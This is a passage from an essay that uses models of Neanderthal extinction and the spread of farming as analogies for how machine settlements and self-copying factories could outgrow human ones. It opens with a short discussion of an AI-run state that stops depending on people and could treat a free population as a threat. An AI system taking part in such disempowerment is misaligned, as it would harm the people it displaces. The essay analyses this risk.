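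In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a virus kills people but leaves data centres running, so the threat of one weakens as a state relies more on machines. If the threat did work, a large free population would be a danger that the state had good reason to reduce. Other sabotage, such as cutting power lines, would hurt machines more, but a state run on AI could also watch its power lines more closely than any government can today.

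## Neanderthals and modern humans: can trade reverse a biological disadvantage?

Two settlements can both gain by trading with each other, but if only one population trades among its own members, the other may end up worse off than if nobody had traded. Three economists have used this idea to explain why the Neanderthals died out.

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for about 200,000 years. They were stronger than modern humans, had brains at least as large and hunted much the same animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005) proposed that modern humans won because they specialised and traded, even if they were individually worse hunters.

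### Two groups hunting the same herds

The model begins without trade. Horan, Shogren and Bulte (2008), in *Competitive Exclusion, Diversification, and the Origins of Agriculture*, use the same hunting equations in a later paper on farming. A household's yearly catch is

m = qex

where x is the amount of game on the land, e is the time the household spends hunting and q is its skill. It spends the rest of its working time making clothes, tools and shelter. If d is the death rate and S is the meat a household needs for subsistence, the population grows each year by the fraction

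d(m/S − 1)

The population therefore holds steady when the catch equals subsistence, which happens when the amount of game is

x* = S/(qe)

The population with the lower x* wins, because it keeps growing and hunting after game has become too scarce to feed the other. This is called competitive exclusion, and it can happen without the two populations fighting or even meeting.

In the 2008 paper, a household needs about 2,900 pounds of live animal a year, and 8 per cent of households die out annually. Suppose one population hunts 5 per cent better than the other. Once it has reduced the game to its own x*, the less skilled hunters catch only 95 per cent of what they need. By the model's equations, their numbers then halve about every 180 years, too slowly for anyone to notice much change in a lifetime.

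Upkeep (S) is also in the formula, so it matters as much as skill. Neanderthals were heavier than modern humans and probably needed 100 to 350 more kilocalories a day in a similar climate. If a modern human needed 3,500 and a Neanderthal 3,675, the difference would cancel out a 5 per cent Neanderthal advantage in hunting.

### Hunters and toolmakers

Horan, Bulte and Shogren then let modern humans specialise. As The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005) describes it, the best hunters hunt, the poor hunters stay behind to make clothes and tools, and the two groups swap what they produce.

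Suppose a group has equal numbers of good and poor hunters. A good hunter brings in 4 units of meat a day and a poor one 2, but either can make one tool a day. Everyone wants to spend 60 per cent of their time or income on meat and the rest on tools. Over ten working days, each person gets:

| | Meat without trade | Tools without trade | Meat with trade | Tools with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good hunter | 24 | 4 | 24 | 6 |
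| Poor hunter | 12 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 18 | 4 | 20 | 5 |

With trade, the good hunters hunt all the time and the poor hunters only make tools, which sell for about 2.7 units of meat each. The average person eats 11 per cent more meat, although nobody has become a better hunter.

Suppose that the Neanderthals nearby don't trade but hunt 5 per cent better at every level of skill. They average 18.9 units of meat, compared with the traders' 20. If subsistence is 18, both populations grow at first. The traders' population stops growing when they have reduced the game by a tenth and their average catch is back to 18. By then the Neanderthals are catching 17 and dying out. They would need to hunt more than 11 per cent better to win. The traders are now more numerous but eat no better than they did before they began to trade.

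In simulations by Horan, Bulte and Shogren, Neanderthals disappear between 2,500 and 30,000 years after competition begins, depending on the parameter values the economists choose. A range that wide would fit almost any extinction date, though The Economist remarks that it brackets the real one. Later radiocarbon dating puts the overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe at 2,600 to 5,400 years, near the short end of the simulated range.

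The gain in the example comes from differences in people's skills, so swapping would add nothing if everyone were equally good at hunting and at making tools. A settlement of identical machines would gain nothing from this kind of trade either, unless it built or trained them for different jobs.

Trade also changes which individuals survive. In Saint-Paul (2006), *On market forces and human evolution*, people who don't trade have to do everything for themselves, so any weakness puts them at a disadvantage, and in the long run only those with the best genes for every task are left. People who trade can buy what they are bad at producing, so some weaker genes persist, but the population is larger than it would be without trade. A population's efficiency therefore depends partly on how it organises its work, and can't be fully measured by comparing one machine with one person.

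### Why only one side would trade

The Neanderthals were the better hunters, and would have won if they had gained as much from trade as modern humans did. Salon's *The paleoeconomic case for free trade* (2006) criticises the economists for not satisfactorily explaining why modern humans traded at all. The economists address this question in Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2006), *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade*, which argues that trading benefits people only if enough others do it.

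For example, a person who works alone might produce 10 units of food. A specialist gets 14 if she finds a trading partner and 8 if she doesn't, but the search uses up 1 unit either way. Specialising is then worthwhile only if at least half of the people she might meet also trade. If people live closer together and the search uses only 0.4 units, two fifths is enough. Of two equally able populations, one can therefore end up trading while the other does not, and the denser one is more likely to start.

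The 2006 paper adds that speech makes trade easier and trade makes speech more useful, so the two may have evolved together. It relies on anatomical arguments that Neanderthals had only primitive speech, whereas The Economist reported a year earlier that they could probably speak. The argument about density doesn't depend on which is right, because Neanderthals living in small, scattered groups might never have started trading even if they could speak well.

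### Children and culture

Chu (2022), in *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy*, leaves trade out and concentrates on land and children. As in Korinek's model, populations grow when they have more food, but here the larger population also occupies more land. If N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations and Z₁ and Z₂ the areas they hold, then

Z₁/Z₂ = (N₁/N₂)^φ

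and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines whether the smaller population survives. If φ is 1, nine times as many people hold nine times as much land. Everyone then has the same amount, and the population that raises more children on it takes over completely. If φ is 0.5, nine times as many people hold only three times as much land, which leaves each member of the smaller population with three times as much as each member of the larger one. As a population shrinks, its members eat better and have more children, and the decline stops.

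In practice the difference is less sharp. Suppose modern humans have a 10 per cent advantage in Chu's overall measure, which combines hunting productivity, hours worked, the cost of raising a child and the desire for children. Suppose also that land and labour matter equally in hunting. Modern humans then end up about one and a half times as numerous as Neanderthals at a φ of 0.5, and almost seven times as numerous at 0.9. At 0.99 the ratio is about 190 million to one, so Neanderthals survive in the model but would in practice be extinct.

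In this model, the population that loses the competition can be better at hunting and live more comfortably than the one that wins. Chu cites evidence that Neanderthals died at about the same rate as early modern humans but had fewer children, perhaps because each child took more resources to raise. In that case, Neanderthals could have eaten better than modern humans until they died out.

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) models the advantage of modern humans as cultural. It adds a level of culture, such as knowledge of tools and hunting methods, to the Lotka-Volterra equations. A larger population can maintain more culture, and more culture lets the same land support more people. The two species may be equally intelligent and still differ greatly in culture.

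This feedback would normally favour the Neanderthals, who were there first and in greater numbers. But a small group of modern humans can displace them completely if its cultural advantage is large enough, according to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*. The group has to arrive with that advantage and grow before losing it. A machine settlement would find this easier, because its founders could bring a copy of everything their parent settlement knew.

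### What the sites and genes show

Modern humans in Europe left stone tools made of materials from elsewhere, and seashell jewellery far from the sea. In a press release on Newswise, Shogren takes this movement of materials over long distances as a sign of trade between groups. He finds no evidence that Neanderthals traded or formally divided their labour, and notes that their technology hardly changed for thousands of years.

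Foragers today often carry materials up to about 50 miles, so a shell found 30 miles inland may never have been traded. Even if it was, trade between distant groups differs from the trade in the model, where hunters and toolmakers in the same population swap meat for tools. As evidence of trade within a population, The Economist points to dwellings with separate spaces for different uses, but the same person could have worked in more than one of those spaces.

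The palaeoanthropologist Eric Delson raised two further objections, reported in History News Network's *Did Free Trade Kill Off the Neanderthals?* (2005). The Gravettians, one of the two cultures Shogren cites for long-range trade, came too late to have driven out the Neanderthals. The model also assumes that people lived on meat alone. If modern humans ate more fish, plants or small animals than Neanderthals did, their diets overlapped less than the model requires.

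Recent finds also make Neanderthals look better organised than the economists assumed. In 2025, archaeologists described a lakeside site at Neumark-Nord in Germany where, about 125,000 years ago, Neanderthals smashed the bones of at least 172 large animals and heated them in water to extract the fat. This required planning and probably some division of tasks, though it is not evidence of trade. Zwart, Peeters and colleagues (2026), in *When Neanderthals and Modern Humans Coexisted*, question the long search for one decisive difference between Neanderthals and modern humans, now that researchers increasingly see the two as similar. A model in which only one side specialises is part of that search.

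Because Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, "extinction" does not fully describe what happened to them. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. If 5,000 Neanderthals had joined and interbred with a population of 250,000 modern humans, their descendants would have about that percentage, and the Neanderthals would have disappeared as a separate population without anyone starving. This calculation is simplified, because natural selection later removed some Neanderthal genes.

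Smithsonian Magazine's *Were Neanderthals Victims of Their Own Success?* covers research suggesting that Neanderthals adapted well to a changing climate by ranging more widely, and that this contributed to their disappearance. Wider ranges would have brought them into contact with modern humans more often, and a small population that interbreeds with a large one is soon absorbed into it. However, Chu cites work by the climate scientist Axel Timmermann in which interbreeding was only a minor cause of the disappearance.

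### Extinction by bad luck

Marcus Feldman, who worked on the cultural model, also helped build a model in which neither species has an advantage. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017) describes how he and Oren Kolodny simulated population sizes and migration without natural selection or environmental change. They assumed that two species could not share a niche forever, so one had to die out in every run. In most of the hundreds of thousands of runs, the Neanderthals were gone within 12,000 years of modern humans' arrival.

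Migration explains why luck favoured modern humans. Suppose a region has room for 100 bands, and whenever one dies out, an offshoot of another, chosen at random, takes its place. A single band of modern humans arriving among 99 Neanderthal bands has a 1 per cent chance that its descendants will eventually fill the region. If it fails, another band can come from Africa and try again. After 69 separate attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 50 per cent, and after 300 it is about 95 per cent. But once the Neanderthals have lost the region, they have no large population elsewhere to send replacements. A settlement with a large home population could outlast an equally efficient neighbour in the same way.

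In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of between 50 and 5,000 over 10,000 years, without modern humans. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest. Difficulty finding mates in a shrinking population could also wipe out populations of up to 1,000, if no more than a quarter of the women gave birth in a given year. When the researchers combined inbreeding and difficulty finding mates with random variation in births and deaths, populations of every size tested could die out. In The Scientist's *Homo sapiens Might Not Be Responsible for Neanderthal Demise*, Vaesen concludes that "humans were not needed for the Neanderthals to go extinct".

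Bad luck alone does not easily explain why Neanderthals disappeared soon after modern humans came, having survived for some 200,000 years, often in small groups. But modern humans could have helped cause the extinction without being any more efficient than Neanderthals. Settling in the valleys between Neanderthal groups, for example, would have made it harder for those groups to find each other.

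Even a slow decline could have led to the Neanderthals' extinction. A population of 5,000 that shrinks by 0.1 per cent a year falls to one member in about 8,500 years. In simulations also reported in Archaeology, the palaeoanthropologist Silvana Condemi and colleagues found that a slight fall in fertility could account for the extinction, whereas war or epidemics would have wiped out the population too quickly.

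The best evidence for competition may be geographical. William Banks and colleagues, whom Chu cites, found in 2008 that the Neanderthals' range shrank before they died out, and attributed this to competition from modern humans, whose range was expanding. But the map would look much the same if bands had replaced each other at random, with newcomers arriving only from one side, so the Neanderthals' disappearance doesn't prove that they were less efficient. To show that, archaeologists would need to know how many people of each kind the same valley could feed, which is very hard to work out from bones and stone tools.

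## Farmers and foragers: expansion without better lives

Archaeologists have rough estimates of how many foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, or early farmers the same land could feed. In *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic*, Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues use estimates that 100 square kilometres of temperate forest could support 7 foragers or 350 farmers. Other researchers use lower ratios of farmers to foragers, closer to 20 to 1 or 5 to 1. By any of these estimates, farmers lived much more densely than foragers. Over several thousand years, they spread from the Near East across most of Europe, where foragers already lived.

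In 1971, Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza measured how fast farming spread across Europe by comparing radiocarbon dates for the earliest farming at 53 sites with each site's distance from the Near East. The relationship was close to a straight line, which means that farming advanced at a fairly steady speed of about 1 kilometre a year. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman repeated the analysis with 735 sites in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (2005) and found a speed of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year. Farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe, so few people would have seen the frontier move far.

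### Why the front moved at a steady speed

The usual model of the advance adds migration to the kind of growth that levels off as land fills up:

∂N/∂t = rN(1 − N/K) + D ∂²N/∂x²

N is the number of farmers per square kilometre at distance x from the starting point, and r and K are again the growth rate on empty land and the carrying capacity. D measures how quickly people spread out as families move in random directions. If everyone moves a distance λ once every τ years, D = λ²/4τ.

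At the outer edge there are so few farmers that N/K is close to zero, and the population grows at the full rate r. Suppose the density of farmers falls by a constant proportion with each kilometre beyond the front, so that N = e^(−s(x − vt)), where v is the speed of the front and s is how steeply the density falls. Putting this into the equation gives vs = r + Ds², or

v = r/s + Ds

The first term is the contribution of growth, which is larger when the edge is shallow, because a thin scatter of farmers is already far ahead and only has to multiply. The second is the contribution of migration, which is larger when the edge is steep. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at s = √(r/D), and then

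v = 2√(rD)

A population that starts in one small area eventually spreads at this minimum speed. *Inference for population dynamics in the Neolithic period* (2013) credits the equation to work that Ronald Fisher and three Soviet mathematicians published in 1937.

Suppose the growth rate r is 0.03 a year and D is 10 square kilometres a year, which corresponds to a family moving about 32 kilometres once every 25 years. The front then advances at 2√(rD), or about 1.1 kilometres a year. If the growth rate doubles, the speed rises to about 1.5 kilometres a year. If families move twice as far, D quadruples and the speed doubles to about 2.2 kilometres a year. On an interstellar frontier, the corresponding quantities would be how fast a colony grows and how far away it founds the next one.

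K does not appear in the formula, so farmers would have advanced just as quickly if their land had fed half as many people, although density still matters once the land is full. Welfare does not appear either, so it can affect the speed only through births, deaths and the distance people move.

Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*, considers the formula inaccurate for human populations and uses a more detailed model of how far people move. The formula also leaves out the years children spend with their parents before settling elsewhere, a delay that slows the front. Pinhasi and colleagues allow for this delay and use the growth and mobility of populations that anthropologists have studied to predict a speed of 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year, which is close to the measured range.

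Speeds also varied widely around this steady average. Farming advanced at 4 to 6 kilometres a year along the Danube and Rhine and at about 10 along Mediterranean coasts. Davison and colleagues calculate that random movement alone could explain these speeds only if D were 16 to 100 times as large there as elsewhere, so they assume instead that people deliberately travelled along the water. In their simulation, adding rivers and coasts cuts the time farming takes to reach the British Isles from 5,500 years to 3,500.

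### More children and worse health

Farming could have made populations grow faster while making life worse. *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers* links farming to earlier weaning and shorter gaps between births, but also to more infectious disease and poorer nutrition. Among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, women usually have children three to five years apart.

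Suppose a forager has a child every four years for 20 years, and half of her five children live to have children. A farmer has one every two and a half years, eight in all, but loses 60 per cent of them. The farmer still averages 3.2 surviving children to the forager's 2.5. With generations of 25 years, the farmers' numbers grow by about 1.9 per cent a year and the foragers' by 0.9 per cent. If people in both groups moved equally far in each generation, the farmers' front would advance about 45 per cent faster, even though a typical farmer would lose nearly five children and a typical forager two or three.

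Skeletons give some support to this picture. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in central and south-east Europe. They found that growth was stunted after farming arrived and gradually recovered over 6,000 years. *Identification of microbial pathogens in Neolithic Scandinavian humans* reports *Salmonella* in the remains of two people from farming-era Scandinavia, who may have died from it, and suggests that denser settlement helped another group of bacteria to spread. But the study covered only 13 farmers, too few to show how common these infections were.

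Researchers disagree about how widespread the decline was. According to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, some studies find sharp falls in body size and more signs of stress in the bones, while a growing number find much smaller differences between foragers and farmers in many regions.

The bones are also hard to interpret. In 1992, the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a long illness marks a skeleton only if the person survives it for a while. A cemetery full of scarred bones may therefore hold tougher or better-fed people than one where the sick died quickly. In Europe, most early farmers descended from immigrants, so if they were shorter than the foragers before them, some of the difference could be inherited rather than caused by hunger.

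So it is uncertain whether farming made people less healthy everywhere. There is much better evidence that it could spread without making them healthier, and the wave model requires only that. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the rise of farming as an example of a change that nobody chose.

### Whose descendants lived on the land

Farming could have spread across Europe because farmers multiplied and moved onto foragers' land, or because foragers learned to farm from their neighbours. Archaeologists argued for decades about which happened, since seeds and pots can look much the same either way. The speed of the spread doesn't show which happened either. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated both processes and found that realistic amounts of learning barely changed the speed,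 although they greatly changed people's ancestry.

They then compared the simulations with the DNA of 618 people from Neolithic Europe. Farmer ancestry was high throughout and fell gradually with distance from its origin in Anatolia, in modern Turkey. In the simulation that best matched the DNA, about one in a thousand farmers at the front converted a forager to farming each year. If the two groups mixed only by having children together, fewer than 3 per cent of couples could have combined a farmer and a forager. Foragers learning to farm made the front about 0.5 per cent faster, whereas earlier estimates based only on the front's speed had gone as high as 40 per cent.

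Other studies of ancient DNA also find large-scale replacement. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) report in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* that newcomers' ancestry replaced 70 to 100 per cent of local ancestry in most of Europe between 6500 and 4000 BCE. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* gives a typical mixture of 80 per cent farmer and 20 per cent forager ancestry. The forager share later rose as farming communities absorbed the remaining foragers. People in Europe today still have 10 to 15 per cent forager ancestry.

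As with the Neanderthals, a small share of forager ancestry doesn't show that anyone starved or died violently. If farmers fill a valley at 20 times the foragers' density and every forager then joins them, forager ancestry ends up at about 5 per cent. But if the foragers join the first few farmers to arrive, their descendants share in the growth that fills the valley, and some go on to settle the next valley.

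Small differences in early mixing therefore add up over many moves. If foragers make up 1 per cent of the founders of each new settlement at the front, the original farmers' ancestry falls to 37 per cent after 100 moves. LaPolice and colleagues find the same sensitivity in their simulations. When the rate of learning is just over three times their best estimate, farmer ancestry drops below half across most of the map, even though the growth and movement of farming populations still drive almost all of the advance.

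The expansion also involved some violence. Archaeologists have found massacre sites and mass graves from about 7,000 years ago in central Europe, and LaPolice and colleagues point out that what they call "learning" could include cases where farmers forced foragers to change their way of life. The case is good evidence that a denser population can take over a continent gradually, but weaker evidence that it can do so without violence.

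### Where foragers held out

Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, tried to measure how strongly farmers and foragers competed. They compared simulations with DNA from 67 people along the route from Anatolia to central Europe. In the simulations that fit best, the farmers' effective population, roughly the number who had children, was about five times the foragers'. The competition coefficient in the Lotka-Volterra equations was about 0.2, which they interpret as the two groups sharing about a fifth of their resources.

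If these population sizes reflect what the land could support, foragers could persist only with a coefficient below 1/5, so the estimate is almost exactly on the boundary between coexistence and exclusion. It could fall on either side, since plausible values run from 0.15 to 0.33 for the coefficient and from three to seven for the population ratio. A losing population shrinks slowly near the boundary, which is consistent with foragers surviving beside farmers for many centuries in parts of central Europe. This does not independently confirm the estimate, because the researchers needed a low coefficient to reproduce that long coexistence.

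Wetlands were the clearest refuge for foragers. Around the lower Rhine and Meuse, early farmers settled the fertile soils to the south, while people in the marshes and river dunes continued to hunt, fish and gather, and farmed a little. Olalde and colleagues find that these wetland communities kept about 50 per cent forager ancestry for some 3,000 years longer than communities in most of Europe. The wetlands were rich in wild food but poorly suited to the first farmers' methods, so the two groups seem to have occupied separate niches.

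Women from farming families evidently joined the wetland forager communities, and they probably brought knowledge of farming with them. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 early and middle Neolithic men whom Olalde and colleagues examined had types common among foragers. But 50 of 71 maternal lines came from farmers.

Farmers and foragers could also exchange goods without mixing much. Foragers in Denmark acquired stone axes from farmers further south for centuries before farming reached them. In north-central Poland, people with only forager ancestry still lived alongside farmers around 4300 BCE, according to *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland*, and in Scandinavia some remained until the early third millennium BCE. Trade may have given farmers a reason to leave such neighbours alone, but its effect is hard to separate from that of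 cold weather and poor soil, which kept farmers away from the same places.

Fort finds that farming spread slowly, at less than 0.66 kilometres a year, in northern Europe, the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea. He concludes that foragers there mostly adopted farming themselves, perhaps because they were numerous or because the crops needed time to adapt to the climate. He acknowledges that farming could also have spread slowly because farmers had fewer surviving children or moved shorter distances. DNA evidence has since weakened the case for adoption in part of the north. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* finds a large shift to Anatolian ancestry when farming reached Denmark about 5,900 years ago.

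The wetland refuge ended after 2500 BCE, when people who used Bell Beaker pottery, and whose ancestors came largely from the eastern steppe, replaced 82 to 87 per cent of the local ancestry. Their descendants then replaced at least 90 per cent of the ancestry of Britain's existing farmers. Both groups in Britain farmed, so a large replacement does not prove that the newcomers could feed far more people from the same land.

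### Replacement or adoption

In most of Europe, the foragers' way of life ended and they left relatively few descendants. In Anatolia, local foragers became farmers, and their descendants carried farming into Europe. Animal herding also seems to have spread through southern Africa mostly by adoption. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* estimates that it spread there at 1.4 to 3.3 kilometres a year, faster than farming spread in Europe. Adoption can be faster than migration because a forager can learn to keep sheep in much less time than a herder takes to raise children who will settle new land.

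A biological civilisation that adopts machines would at first resemble the Anatolian foragers. The same families would keep their land and make their living in a new way. But unlike wheat, which needs a farmer, machines might be able to found new settlements without people. As long as people go to each new settlement and take machines with them, the civilisation has changed its way of life. Machines that go alone replace people as settlers at the frontier, even if the people at home own them and get richer.

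Adoption also helps people spread only if they can keep up with the front. In LaPolice and colleagues' model, a converted forager multiplies and migrates as fast as someone born a farmer. People who adopt machines would still have to raise children, which takes about two decades. Suppose a settlement of people and machines doubles every 25 years, because it won't expand without people, while a machine-only settlement doubles every year. If both send settlers equally far and equally often, the mixed settlement would spread a fifth as fast, according to the wave formula.

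## A factory that copies itself: how fast machine settlements could grow

A machine-only settlement that doubled every year would soon far outgrow human settlements, but no machine settlement has ever doubled without human help. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe a 100-ton "seed" for the factory, very roughly the mass that four Apollo missions could have landed.

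After the seed lands, robots unpack it, pave a floor and set up the factory on it. The factory is a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots dig soil from a pit around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates it into metals, minerals and gases. Other machines cast and cut parts from aluminium, magnesium, iron and basalt, and assembly robots put the parts together.

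| Part of the factory | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Making parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse, vehicles, navigation beacons | 3.1–4.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The power estimates are even rougher, ranging from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7. The total mass leaves out the equipment for making electronics, for which the team had only a tentative estimate of 3 tons.

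The team chose a mass of 100 tons and a copying time of one year as trial values, then checked that the parts could plausibly add up to them. The doubling time is therefore closer to an assumption than a result.

In the growth table, each working year also takes up two calendar years, presumably because the lunar night stops a solar-powered factory half the time. Ten doublings then take 20 calendar years from the day the first factory is ready. The result is 1,024 factories, which together can make 102,400 tons of goods in a working year.

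Factories can grow faster by cooperating. Two factories working on the same copy finish it in half a year, and the new one can start helping with the next. In the best case, the number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each working year instead of 2. Freitas and Gilbreath's most striking claim is that output could match all of human industry in 18 years. That figure assumes this faster schedule and counts only working years, so the growth would take 36 calendar years.

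About 3 billion factories would cover the whole Moon, and simple doubling would reach that number in about 63 calendar years. Growth could slow much earlier, because a factory surrounded by others has no room beside it for a copy. Unless surrounded factories can send material past their neighbours, only the factories at the edge can keep multiplying.

### The last few per cent

Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own needs that a factory can meet. It applies to materials and parts, energy, and the information that controls the work. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a fully closed factory must make all its own parts and every tool for making them.

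The list of parts that a self-copying factory must make might never end, because each new tool has parts of its own. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools to make them have another 500 kinds. If those need 250 more, and so on, the list stops at 2,000. But if every 1,000 kinds require another 1,000, it never stops. We know the list can be finite because the world economy makes all its new machines with existing ones, but it has a whole planet and billions of workers. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

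Raw materials are an easier problem. With the 18 elements in the lunar design, the factory has to process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its own mass. With the 84 elements that American industry uses, it would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms, because some of them are very rare on the Moon. Any of the designs could reach 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms, so most of the digging is for the last 10 per cent.

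It might therefore be cheaper to import that tenth. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 4 to 10 per cent of the mass would have to come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 4 per cent, each new 100-ton factory needs only 4 tons of these parts, but the tenth doubling adds 512 factories and needs 2,048 tons in a single working year.

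Now suppose that Earth can send only 100 tons per working year, enough for 25 new factories.

| Working years | Factories with unlimited imports | Imports needed that year (tons) | Factories with 100 tons of imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 157 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 282 |

After the fifth doubling, the settlement stops growing exponentially and adds 25 factories a year. It reaches 1,024 after 45 working years instead of 10. Halving the imports per factory to 2 per cent would allow only one more doubling before exponential growth stopped.

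Other designs also depend on supplies from Earth. The National Space Society describes a space factory that would produce about 100,000 tons a year, mostly from lunar material. It would still need about 4,400 tons of materials and components from Earth, and the satellites it built would need another 3,400 tons during assembly.

### Starting with a workshop

Four NASA scientists and engineers later proposed a cheaper way to begin. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes landing a workshop that cannot copy itself and using it to gradually build more capable equipment. The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tons and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled from Earth.

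The workshop's first products are made of crude alloys and weigh two and a half times as much as the equipment that makes them. Their electronics come from Earth. Later generations make better metals, then plastics, circuit boards and finally the machines that make chips. The sixth generation needs nothing from Earth.

In a spreadsheet model with a new generation every two years, the lunar industry ends up with 40,000 tons of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. This requires launching 41 tons in total. If the factories work at half speed, launching 12 tons is enough, but the industry reaches only 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots by the sixth generation.

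If industry on the Moon never makes its own chips, the mass launched to supply them grows exponentially along with the industry, even though each chip weighs almost nothing.

The results are also sensitive to other assumptions. Cutting the time with sunlight from 70 to 40 per cent shrinks the final industry more than tenfold. In the fast version, each printer must make half a kilogram of parts an hour, but printers on sale at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could take ten years, so Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them. They also leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators. The robots would have to become steadily more independent. By the end of the process, they would have to reach what Moravec called the "mouse" level, at which machines learn from success and failure.

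### Doubling an industrial base on Earth

A factory on Earth has air, water and suppliers, so its growth depends less on launches than on how quickly industry as a whole can reproduce its equipment. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated that speed from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that production methods are otherwise the same as in 2017.

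The calculation goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. For an economy with only one industry, it reduces to

g = (1 − a − d)/k

where g is the fastest possible growth rate. For each dollar of yearly output, a is the cost of materials, d the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and k the value of the equipment in use. If a is 0.50, d is 0.10 and k is 0.60, the industry has 40 cents left from each dollar and needs 60 cents to add another dollar of capacity. It grows by 0.67 a year and doubles in about a year. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries at once.

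Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. Extra factories are also of little use without extra workers, but robots could do that work. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour saves its purchase price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

The more technical version of Binder's analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. With factories running the same hours as today, the results are:

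| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| Waiting for deliveries and construction | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Some output going to consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 |

Running every plant around the clock would shorten the last figure to about 1.2 years. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the second figure would rise to 2.1 years.

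These rates apply to an economy that already specialises in reproducing itself. Machinery would make up about 17 per cent of its output, compared with 1 per cent today. The shift would take several years, because machine tools would be scarce at first and electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought also estimated a doubling time of about a year with full automation, in *The industrial explosion* (2025). A reader commented on their essay that fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days, and imagined growing robots the same way. But fruit flies eat sugar and yeast that other organisms have made, so their doubling time is a fair guide to how fast robots could be assembled, but not to how fast the supply chain behind them could grow.

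The supply chain is also the main point of dispute about Binder's estimate. In the comments on *AI industrial takeoff*, another posting of the same analysis, a reader says that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be difficult with current technology. The reader thinks this could be the main bottleneck, but that growth could probably still be fairly fast. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build far more chip plants in advance. He accepts that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. On the Moon, chips are a tiny share of the mass, but growth still stops if nobody can make them, so a part's small share of cost is weak evidence that it will not limit growth.

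*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A repost of it has a preface whose writer thinks Binder has shown that such growth is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The tables measure how fast machines could multiply if AI could do every job and owners reinvested most of the output, but they don't show that either condition will hold.

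### What robots build in 2026

Robots already help to make robots, mainly as arms that weld, lift and assemble parts on production lines. People still run the factories and most of the supply chain, and they build the new factories.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. Most of these robots went to research or marketing because they could do little useful work. Robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, are a more cautious guide to growth. Manufacturers made about 570,000 of them, and output takes about eight years to double.

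Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière expect that building these plants would take about 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Building a new plant takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost doesn't matter, and usually two years or more in the West.

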